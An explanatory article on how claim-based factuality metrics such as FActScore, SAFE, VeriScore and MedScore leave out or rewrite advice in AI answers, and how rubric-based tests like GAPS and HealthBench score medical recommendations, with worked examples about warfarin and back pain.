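# Evaluating AI advice and recommendations that factuality scores leave out

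## What do factuality scores count, and what do they leave out?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a large language model's writing is true. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their longer answers often mix true and false statements, so a developer learns little from one verdict on the whole answer. Researchers therefore mostly use a claim check, in which software splits the answer into short claims, tests each one against evidence and reports how many the evidence supports.

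Several widely used methods for checking claims skip advice, recommendations and opinions, on the grounds that outside evidence cannot show them to be true or false. But these are often the parts of an answer that people act on. Researchers evaluate them by scoring answers against criteria written by experts, asking experts to choose between two answers, and running trials with users.

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. A sensible reply might have five sentences. The table marks which of them remain after a claim check that keeps only verifiable claims, meaning statements about an event or state that outside evidence could show to be true or false.

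| Sentence in the reply | What it is | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin slows blood clotting. | Fact | Yes |
| Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. | Fact | Yes |
| Do not take ibuprofen for your knee; ask your pharmacist what you can take instead. | Advice | No |
| If your stools turn black, go to an emergency department straight away. | Advice | No |
| Try not to worry, you were right to ask first. | Reassurance | No |

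A web search would support both facts, so the reply would score as fully accurate. If the third sentence instead told the patient to take the ibuprofen, the score would not change, because the list would still contain the same two true facts.

### The four steps of a claim check

The first step is extraction, in which a language model reads the answer, usually one sentence at a time, and lists the separate claims in it. In the retrieval step, the software looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search. In the verification step, a language model compares each claim with that evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Aggregation then turns the labels into a number. The simplest is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports.

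In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted the operations needed to check an average answer, which has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. Checking the answer takes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model, for a total of about 60 operations and about 100 seconds. The searches and verification calls use only the list of claims, so they cannot recover a sentence that the extraction model left out.

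### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

The pattern goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked three commercial models for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. For an answer y, the score is

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in y)

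and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it does not decline to answer. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that came within two percentage points of the human scores.

The formula rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates as its basis: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. A reply to a patient meets them much less well. Equal weighting alone is a problem, because a wrong dose lowers an answer's score exactly as much as a wrong date for the drug's discovery.

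Even the biographies contained opinions that were scored as facts. Of the 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues reviewed, five were subjective, including a journalist's praise for an actor that the system had copied from Wikipedia. They warned that the metric does not suit open-ended or debatable content and does not account for information that a good answer needed but left out. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

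The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE; Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies by checking claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A claim such as "He won the prize that year" is useless as a search query, so SAFE rewrites each claim to stand on its own, then discards claims that look irrelevant to the question. But as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VeriScore*, SAFE's extraction prompt is FActScore's with a short task description added at the start. SAFE therefore still extracts nearly everything in the text, including opinions and anecdotes.

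Song and colleagues built VeriScore to fix this, and they left out advice and opinion to make the scoring fair. When a metric extracts everything, it also checks analogies and suggestions. The search finds nothing to support them, so the model loses points for sentences that never asserted a fact. If such a metric extracted five items from the warfarin reply and found support only for the two facts, it would report 40% precision for an answer with no errors.

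VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". They call this a working definition rather than a formal one. The modifiers are details, such as time and place, that identify which real people, things or happenings the claim is about. "Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in 1993" describes an event, while a sentence giving a town's location describes a state. The instructions to the extraction model exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice and instructions. In VeriFastScore, the faster successor, the definition itself excludes advice.

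Song and colleagues tested the new extraction step by showing three annotators 120 texts, each with a list of claims from VeriScore and another from SAFE. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgments, and 19 of those 26 were close calls. They objected to entries such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number".

That result is lopsided partly because the set-up favoured VeriScore. Annotators were told to prefer the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. The study also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed a few of the entries that counted against SAFE, though in a separate trial on five texts, more than half of what it removed was relevant. The vote is good evidence that VeriScore separates verifiable text from the rest, but nobody asked the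 annotators whether the rest mattered to the person who asked the question.

How much text drops out depends heavily on the kind of writing. Song and colleagues ran the extractor on GPT-4's answers to 200 prompts in each of several domains and divided the number of verifiable claims by the number of sentences:

| Domain | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
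| Lay explanations of how things work | 1.71 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

Of the domains in the table, the shared conversations are probably the closest to everyday use, and they yield less than half as many claims per sentence as the biographies used to develop the method. None of the domains consists of advice. The closest material in the study is Scruples, a collection of anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Most of those texts produced no verifiable claims, so the team sampled fewer of them when it trained a cheaper extractor, because they were of little use as training data.

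VeriScore also misses much factual content. For *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In the final sample, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. VeriScore extracted at least one claim from only 68% of those factual sentences. SAFE did so for 99.5%, but it also extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that had none. Some caution is warranted because Metropolitansky and Larson were presenting a rival extractor, which performed best overall. But the gap between the two older tools is too large to dismiss for that reason. SAFE extracted 22,786 claims from the same material, and VeriScore extracted 7,420.

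Whether a line is advice sometimes depends on its context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which is a recommendation under a heading about steps that businesses should take, but a factual claim to check under a heading about what one company did last year. An extractor that is given only a few sentences of context may miss the heading, which matters for any advice a chatbot gives as a bulleted list.

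### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Precision alone rewards a model for saying very little, so SAFE and VeriScore combine it with a measure of quantity. Let C be the list of claims from an answer r, |C| the length of that list, and S(r) the number of claims on it that the evidence supports. Then

Precision: P(r) = S(r) ÷ |C|

Recall at K: R(r) = S(r) ÷ K, with a ceiling of 1

F1 at K: F(r) = 2 × P(r) × R(r) ÷ (P(r) + R(r)), or 0 if S(r) = 0

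and a model's VeriScore is the average of F1 at K over all prompts in a domain. (The formula for S that Song and colleagues print divides by |C| once too often. Their own text calls S the number of supported claims, and Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define it that way.) With K at 20, an answer with 15 claims of which 12 are supported has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.69.

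K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each domain, VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for shared conversations. The choice of K affects scores a lot. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination benchmarks, cites SAFE results in which GPT-4 Turbo's score falls from 95.0 to 66.4 when K rises from 64 to 178. VeriFastScore also changes the formula, counting every verifiable claim in the answer towards recall, whether or not it is supported.

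"Recall" is a slightly misleading name here, because it ordinarily means the share of the claims an answer should make that it does make. Recall at K uses no list of claims the answer should make, so any K supported claims earn a full score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured how much credit goes to claims that are true but irrelevant. For models that answered at length, filtering out those claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general fact-seeking instructions. These drops are an upper bound, because a human audit found that the filter also removed many relevant claims.

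VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% of them, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 42%, mostly because the results never mentioned some part of the claim. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, among claims on which both human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision on biographies by about twenty points.

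### Which of these metrics are in use in 2026?

VeriScore is still a standard tool. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues used it to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Luo and colleagues made it their main metric in May and also used it to label training data. *ElementCheck* (2026), a newer metric, includes SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore among its baselines, and *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, includes comparisons with SAFE and VeriScore.

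The newest designs mainly aim to make checking more efficient and improve the quality of the evidence. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with an agent, a model that chooses its own next step. The agent groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low, and stores evidence for reuse. Its output is still a list of claims, each labelled supported or unsupported.

AI companies publish similar figures. The charts in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) include error rates on FActScore's biography prompts. OpenAI reports average hallucination rates of 1.0% to 5.7% for five models with web access (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*) and 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models without it (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). For answers to real users, it reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims are incorrect and that an average response contains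 7.2 correct claims (*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*).

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new model makes any error in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and how often it repeats the flagged error. Such a test would include bad advice only if a user had reported it as a factual error.

If the best models with web access now get only about one claim in a hundred wrong on such prompts, checking claims is becoming less useful for telling these models apart. More of the difference between good and poor answers is presumably in the sentences that factuality scores leave out.

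### Why exclusion is not neutral

The formulas show that advice can affect a response's score even when the score doesn't count it. The earlier case of the patient on warfarin, with K set at 2, is an example.

In the dangerous version, the reply states the two true facts and then tells the patient to take the ibuprofen anyway. Extraction yields only the two facts as claims, and the evidence supports both, so |C| = 2 and S = 2. Precision and recall are both 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so F1 at K is also 1, a perfect score.

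The sound version of the reply leaves out the background and tells the patient not to take ibuprofen, to ask the pharmacist for an alternative, and to go to an emergency department if black stools appear. Every sentence is advice, so extraction yields no claims, S = 0, and F1 at K is 0 by definition.

A defender of claim checks can fairly say of the dangerous case that the metric measures facts, and that advice needs a separate measure. The sound case is harder to defend this way, because its score of zero is averaged with the scores of answers that were actually wrong. The score is also easy to raise. Adding the sentence about blood clotting raises it from 0 to 0.67, and adding that ibuprofen went on sale in Britain in 1969 raises it to 1, though that fact is of no use to the patient.

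Real scores show a milder form of the same effect. On a set of short-answer questions, Song and colleagues found that the evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of claims from Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic. Haiku still got the higher VeriScore, because it made 5.5 claims per answer to GPT-4o's 3.4, and K was 4.

An evaluator could instead leave answers without claims out of the average. Amatya and colleagues show how much this choice can change a score. One of their models had learned to reply in a word or so, and most of its replies to general instructions contained no claim. Its precision was 0.101 with those replies scored as zero and 0.781 with them left out. For advice, leaving out such answers is perhaps fairer than scoring them as zero, but then an answer made up wholly of recommendations goes unexamined, whether it is good or bad. Going back to extracting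 everything brings back the unfair penalty that VeriScore was designed to remove.

### Rubrics, graders and pairwise preference

The main alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write for one question or share across many. Criteria usually carry points, and penalty criteria carry negative points. An answer either meets a criterion or does not. Its score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could earn.

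For the patient on warfarin, a rubric might give 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 3 for naming a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care and 2 for asking what other medicines the patient takes. It might also deduct 5 for calling the combination safe. The sound reply that scored 0 above would earn 8 points out of 10. The dangerous reply would earn none, and would lose 5 if it also called the combination safe. A rubric can account for bad advice and omissions, but only if its author anticipated them.

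The grader is the person or language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This can take judgment, such as when deciding whether "ask your pharmacist about other options" counts as advising against ibuprofen, so two graders using the same rubric can give the same answer different scores.

Longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics, a weakness rubrics share with recall at K. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria on HealthBench, its rubric-based test of health answers. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

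In a pairwise preference test, a judge, often an expert in the field, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one without needing a list. Annotators compared the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore in the same way. The judge can weigh facts, advice, tone and omissions together, including faults that no rubric author foresaw. But the result is only relative, so if both replies told the patient to take the ibuprofen, the judge would still pick one.

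## Can a recommendation be rewritten as claims to check?

VeriScore discards advice, but a claim checker could instead rewrite it as statements that can be tested against evidence. How much of the advice this would make checkable depends on what the recommendation contains. For example, a chatbot could end almost any reply about back pain with "If the pain gets worse, call a doctor."

### The parts of a recommendation

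The sentence rests on some factual premises, a condition, a goal that it never mentions, and a step from these to the action.

| Part | In this example | Can evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Worsening back pain is sometimes a sign of a disease that needs prompt treatment, and a doctor can find and treat it. | Yes |
| Condition | The pain gets worse. | Partly. Studies can show whether worsening pain is a good warning sign, but only the patient can tell whether it has happened. |
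| Goal | Avoiding lasting harm is worth the cost and bother of a call. | No. A survey can show what most patients want, but not what this one should want. |
| Step to the action | Calling a doctor is therefore better than waiting, taking a painkiller or going to hospital. | Partly. A trial can compare these options once someone has chosen which outcomes to measure. |

The premises can all be true while the advice is wrong. Suppose the patient has also gone numb around the groin, which can mean something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. Worsening pain is still a warning sign, and doctors can still treat the cause, but this patient should go to an emergency department now. The mistake is in moving from the premises to the action, because the right action depends on who is asking and what else they could do.

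A trial can only partly test that step. If patients who called a doctor had fewer complications but more needless scans, someone would still have to decide which mattered more, and the answer would depend on what the goals were.

### How MedScore turns advice into claims

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, built a claim check for answers to patients' questions that keeps advice and rewrites it. They started by listing what goes wrong when FActScore's extraction step, designed for biographies, processes medical answers. A claim can be:

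- unverifiable, because it reports a conversation or offers sympathy ("I spoke to your doctor")
- hallucinated, such as "The tests are rare", taken from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon"
- incomplete, such as "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which has lost the same "if"
- incorrectly structured, usually because it is still a command ("Keep the splint on")
- dependent on context, with an "it" or a "these exercises" that nobody could look up
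- redundant, repeating another claim with a small change.

The last fault on their list is omission, where important information in the answer yields no claim at all.

MedScore's instructions to the extraction model address these faults. Each fact must keep the conditions in the original sentence. The model removes phrases such as "I recommend" and turns commands into statements that doing something "is helpful for some conditions". In one worked example, the sentence about rare tests becomes "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful." By the same rule, the line about back pain would become something like "Calling a doctor is helpful for people whose back pain gets worse."

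Rewriting the advice as a claim would help with the patient on warfarin. An instruction to take ibuprofen would become the claim that ibuprofen is helpful for knee pain in people who take warfarin, and a good medical source would count against it. But this only works if the extractor keeps the condition. If it leaves out the warfarin, the claim becomes that ibuprofen is helpful for knee pain, which is true, so the dangerous advice would raise the score.

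Keeping every detail can also make a supported claim look unsupported, as Gunjal and Durrett (2024) showed in *Molecular Facts* with general-knowledge answers from ChatGPT. They argue that a claim should carry enough context to stand alone and no more, because the evidence must confirm each added detail. To test this, they generated articles that supported everything in an answer except one side detail. When a simple prompt was used to add context, 13% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported because they now included that detail. With the more restrictive prompt from SAFE, 4% did. Human reviewers agreed that the context was excessive in 73% of the changed claims from the simple prompt and 44% of those from SAFE's. Deciding how much context to keep is harder for medical advice, because the patient's age or a second drug may be a side detail in one answer and the main point of another.

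The word "helpful" also leaves out what the action is better than and how strongly the writer urged it, so "you could call a doctor" and "you must call a doctor" would probably produce the same claim. Sometimes the claim omits the advice altogether. One person in Huang and colleagues' data suggested treating a fever with a lukewarm bath that has rubbing alcohol in it. Doctors warn against this because the body can absorb enough alcohol to cause poisoning. MedScore's version was "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water", which is true whether or not the bath is safe. Huang and colleagues list it as a valid claim.

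### How much more does it extract?

Huang and colleagues compared MedScore with FActScore and VeriScore on two sets of answers. They built the first, AskDocsAI, from 300 questions on a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. A language model rewrote each doctor's reply to make it clearer and kinder, under instructions to add no new diagnosis or treatment. The second, PUMA, is an existing dataset of about 10,000 shorter and generally lower-quality answers that ordinary users posted on Yahoo! Answers.

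| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocsAI: claims per response | 28.60 | 13.62 | 3.87 |
| AskDocsAI: responses with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.67% |
| PUMA: claims per answer | 13.30 | 6.93 | 2.49 |
| PUMA: answers with no claims | 0% | 10.09% | 53.69% |

VeriScore therefore finds nothing to check in about one in seven of the doctor-based responses and over half of the Yahoo answers. MedScore also finds nothing to check in a tenth of the Yahoo answers, presumably because some of them lack content (one reads, in full, "powder.").

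A higher count is only useful if the claims are valid. Two of MedScore's authors checked the claims from three AskDocsAI responses by hand. They judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid (19%), 28 of MedScore's 39 (72%) and 9 of VeriScore's 10 (90%). Three responses are far too few to make these percentages reliable, and the checkers used the list of faults that MedScore was built to avoid. Still, MedScore producing 28 valid claims to VeriScore's 9 is consistent with Metropolitansky and Larson's finding that VeriScore misses much factual content.

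In a larger test on PUMA, MedScore led only after a penalty for missing claims. Human annotators had already labelled passages in the PUMA answers as causes, suggestions, information, experiences or questions. Huang and colleagues counted a claim as verifiable if it followed from a passage of the first three kinds. By that measure, VeriScore scored 82%, MedScore 65% and FActScore 60%. Penalising every answer that contained such a passage but yielded no claims lowered VeriScore to 47% and MedScore to 63%. Since suggestions count as verifiable here, VeriScore loses points partly for leaving out advice, which it is designed to do.

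Other medical checkers differ in which advice they treat as claims to check. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain hospital discharges to patients, counts medication instructions and warning signs as claims that are true or false of the patient's care. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) checks claims about treatment but excludes generic advice to consult a clinician. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compares a care plan with the doctor-patient conversation and drops phrases such as "monitor symptoms" because nothing in the conversation could confirm them. "If the pain gets worse, call a doctor" would count as a claim in *DischargeBench* but probably not in the other two.

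### The same claims against different sources

Once MedScore has its list of claims, it can verify them in three ways. It can ask a language model to judge from its own knowledge, compare the claims with the doctor's original reply, or search a collection of medical literature called MedCorp. (Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the collection because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas.) The share of MedScore's claims that passed varied widely:

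| Source of the verdict | AskDocsAI | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, from its own knowledge | 95% | 92% |
| The doctor's original reply | 93% | not available |
| GPT-4o, from its own knowledge | 70% | 82% |
| Medical literature | 63% | 61% |

On AskDocsAI, the score for identical claims varies by 32 percentage points depending on the check. The highest scores are the least informative. OpenBioLLM also accepted 84% of FActScore's claims, although most of those in the hand-checked sample were faulty, while GPT-4o accepted 32%. Agreement with the doctor's reply shows that the rewriting model stayed close to its source, but it is weak evidence that the doctor was right. The literature check rejects true claims when the search finds no relevant passage, and it accepts claims so general that many documents seem to support them.

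The comparison between columns is more worrying because GPT-4o accepted a larger share of claims from the Yahoo users than from the responses based on doctors' replies, and the literature check scored the two almost the same. Vague, familiar advice may be easier to confirm than specific advice. But a score that can't distinguish doctors from anonymous strangers doesn't yet measure whether advice is good. Huang and colleagues recommend against relying on any single factuality score.

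Sometimes there is no evidence to check a claim against. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims that patients had posted on Reddit. For each claim, software retrieved ten summaries of randomised trials. In the final round, the experts all judged the same five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgments they found no retrieved trial relevant. For example, one patient with epilepsy wondered whether grapefruit changes how two seizure drugs work, but no trial has examined this. The experts found that such gaps exist because some claims involve no treatment that a trial could test, and some trials would be unethical, impractical or of little use to medicine.

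Five claims are a small sample, and a search that included other kinds of study would probably have found more evidence. The claims were also patients' beliefs, not a chatbot's recommendations. But the same gaps would affect much everyday advice, because researchers are unlikely to run a trial of, for example, whether people with worsening back pain should call a doctor.

### Criteria derived from clinical guidelines

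Clinical guidelines can fill some of these gaps. A panel of experts has already reviewed the evidence, decided which outcomes matter and recommended an action. Checking advice against a guideline therefore tests both the premises and the step from them to the recommended action, provided the patient shares the panel's goals.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim check of this kind for cancer treatment. It checks claims against both guidelines and the question itself, because a true statement about the patient could otherwise fail when no guideline mentions that patient. On 40 real cases from a hospital's tumour board, where specialists meet to plan treatment, it caught only 46% of the claims that a human reader judged wrong. Correcting the claims it flagged improved half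 of the answers, a substantial gain for such difficult cases, but made 7.5% of them worse. One scientist did the rating, under supervision.

A guideline can also supply the criteria for a rubric. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, did this for lung cancer, starting from an American guideline, the works it cites, and further references up to three steps back. An AI agent writes the rubric for each question in five steps:

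1. It restates the question in terms of a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome, a format known as PICO.
2. It looks for evidence in a fixed order, with guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies.
3. If it finds too little, it relaxes the search, for instance by accepting a broader population.
4. It summarises the evidence and records how certain it is, following GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence and the strength of recommendations.
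5. It turns the summary into criteria that earn points, sorted into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and penalty criteria sorted by the harm an error could do.

The PICO format specifies the population, intervention, comparator and outcome, which a claim that advice "is helpful" leaves out. For the back pain advice, the comparator might be waiting another week and the outcome might be lasting nerve damage. Naming an outcome also states a goal, in this case avoiding nerve damage.

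The scoring works as in the earlier warfarin rubric, except that the total cannot fall below 0 and any critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, sets the score to 0. A reply that told someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen could score 0, however many true facts it contained.

Chen and colleagues present this as a fix for a weakness in HealthBench, OpenAI's physician-written test. They say physicians write and weight its criteria "without a transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another", so nobody can tell whether a high-scoring answer matches the best evidence. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar complaint in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They add that relying on expert opinion can build regional habits and personal quirks into the scores, which matters most in poorer countries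 where diseases and guidelines differ.

The complaint is fair about what the criteria state explicitly, but perhaps less fair about where their content comes from. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench's version for clinicians and traced about 86% of those about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Physicians seem to draw heavily on guidelines even when nobody asks them to cite one. GAPS also relies on human judgment, since GRADE has no rule for how many points a must-have is worth compared with a nice-to-have.

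The published GAPS set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. Its automatic grading agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time. This supports the grading but does not show that the agent chose the right criteria. Two later projects extend the approach. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) splits the retrieved evidence, instead of the answer, into atomic facts and combines them with the constraints in the user's question to form criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) writes criteria that account for how certain the evidence is, but its rubrics are still drafts by one author, and physicians have not yet checked the grading.

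### Patients whom guidelines do not fit

Kaul and Khurshid object to taking guidelines as the truth about treatment. They argue that guidelines set general professional standards, and that panels update them slowly and keep them simple enough to follow. Their main example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and an unsteady gait, who often missed her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to reduce it was lowering her potassium. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily version, and the treatment worked.

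When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines, it recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. Its answer followed the heart failure guidelines but missed that one drug was causing the symptom another was treating. The answer might well have scored highly on a rubric derived from the same guidelines.

One case, chosen because the doctor's plan succeeded, cannot show that departing from guidelines is usually wise. In large studies, doctors' adherence to guidelines was only about 55% to 60%, and Kaul and Khurshid accept that some of the shortfall comes from outdated or missing knowledge. The case does show where guideline-derived criteria are weakest, and GAPS has the same limit. Its pipeline excludes patient cases for which it finds no adequate evidence, and only seven of its 92 questions concern cases that the evidence only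 partly covers. Those seven were also the hardest. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on them, compared with 0.72 on factual questions, and every other model scored below 0.35 on the seven.

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying criteria to guidelines, with a "contextual override" that could allow for patients the guidelines don't fit. Someone would still have to decide when the override applies.

### What rewriting leaves out

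Rewriting advice as a claim to check often means removing details about the person it was for. The instructions in *When Rubrics Fail* explicitly do this, turning an order to keep "this 80-year-old" from eating or drinking until doctors have assessed the risk of stroke into a claim about any patient with a suspected mini-stroke. A source can confirm the general claim even if nobody has checked whether it suits this patient.

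Rewriting advice as claims to check can also lose the patient's goal. One of the Reddit users in the study by Joseph and colleagues took medication for ADHD and found that it stopped working for the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. The user did not want to take the contraceptive pill and asked whether herbs "proven" to regulate the cycle would help with ADHD. A checker could correctly judge whether herbs regulate the cycle and still miss what the user wanted, which was for the medication to work all month. It would also leave unchallenged the user's assumption that the cycle was to blame, which the experts thought was wrong.

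Rewriting advice as claims also gives it weight that doesn't match its importance. Factual precision weights all claims equally, so advice that splits into more claims counts for more. "Call an ambulance" would produce one claim, while a sentence about becoming more active after surgery produces six in one of MedScore's worked examples. Three of those six are that small steps include sitting in a chair, standing and walking.

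Rewriting also can't recover advice that the answer never gave, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. To find an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have included. *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write medical guidelines, gets this list by splitting an expert guideline into claims, then counts how many the AI's version covers. A patient's question comes with no reference answer to split, so someone has to write the list as a rubric.

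Trade-offs between goals are even harder to rewrite as claims to check. In the case of the 87-year-old, a claim check might confirm both that the extra drugs help people with heart failure and that patients who already miss doses tend to do worse with more pills. These two findings support different prescriptions. The better choice depends partly on how much she values a simpler routine compared with more protection for her heart, and another patient with the same condition could reasonably choose differently.

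## How do physician-written rubrics score medical advice?

A physician who reads a patient's whole message can judge which goals and circumstances matter in that case and use that judgment to write criteria for a good answer. OpenAI built HealthBench, released in May 2025, from such criteria. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues note in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) that HealthBench has become the most widely used health benchmark, and that Anthropic and Meta now report scores on it too.

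### What HealthBench contains

OpenAI wrote the test with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, which according to The Decoder span 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. The conversations range from a single message to several exchanges, and each ends with a message that the model under test has to answer. The users are patients, other members of the public and health professionals.

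The conversations are realistic but invented. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they came from synthetic generation and from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so a model's score does not estimate how often it gives good answers in ordinary use.

Every conversation has its own rubric. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI sorts the criteria into five axes, each a different kind of quality:

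| Axis | What its criteria cover | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer includes the important steps, risks and next actions | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether it is correct, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear | 33% |
| Context awareness | Whether it suits the user's role and location, and asks for missing facts | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether this user could easily understand it | 8% |
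| Instruction following | Whether it does what the user asked, as far as that is safe | 4% |

Only a third of the criteria concern accuracy, which is the quality that a claim check measures. The largest group deals with omissions.

OpenAI also divides the conversations into seven themes. The two largest are global health (1,097 conversations), where the advice has to fit local diseases and resources, and responding under uncertainty (1,071). The others are communication suited to the user's expertise (919), context-seeking (594), emergency referrals (482), health data tasks such as writing up a visit (477), and response depth, or giving the right amount of detail (360).

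The HealthBench Consensus subset covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which describe important behaviour that physicians had agreed on. Physicians agreed less about whether particular answers met the criteria; *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found a split in 22.5% of cases. The HealthBench Hard subset consists of 1,000 conversations that the leading models of early 2025 handled especially badly.

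### How the points become a score

OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, grades each criterion separately, making about ten decisions for an average answer. As in the warfarin rubric, the score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available.

The patient with worsening back pain and numbness around the groin can serve as an example. Suppose a physician wrote these four criteria for the conversation:

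- Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now (+10)
- Asks whether the patient has trouble passing urine (+5)
- Explains that only an examination can establish the cause (+5)
- Recommends stretches or exercises (−8)

One reply sends the patient to the emergency department, asks about passing urine and suggests some gentle stretches in the meantime. It meets the first, second and fourth criteria, so its score is

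(10 + 5 − 8) ÷ (10 + 5 + 5) = 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35

Without the stretches, the reply would score 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The denominator excludes the 8-point penalty, so an answer can lose points by doing harm but can't earn any by avoiding it. VeriScore would give both versions 0 because it would find no verifiable claims in either.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents an open-source version of the test, works through a longer rubric. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. She asks what she should know. The criteria are:

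| Criterion | Points | Did the sample answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains indication for insulin therapy | +5 | Yes |
| Provides safety monitoring instructions | +7 | Yes |
| Addresses needle phobia concerns | +6 | Yes |
| Recommends consulting healthcare provider for dosing | +4 | Yes |
| Fabricates additional clinical information | −8 | No |
| Gives overly complex technical explanation | −2 | No |

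The sample answer scores 22 ÷ 22 = 1. If it had ignored her fear of needles, it would have scored 16 ÷ 22, or about 0.73, even though everything in it would still have been true. The example may be an illustration rather than an item from the dataset, because some of its criteria are labeled "safety", which is not one of HealthBench's axes.

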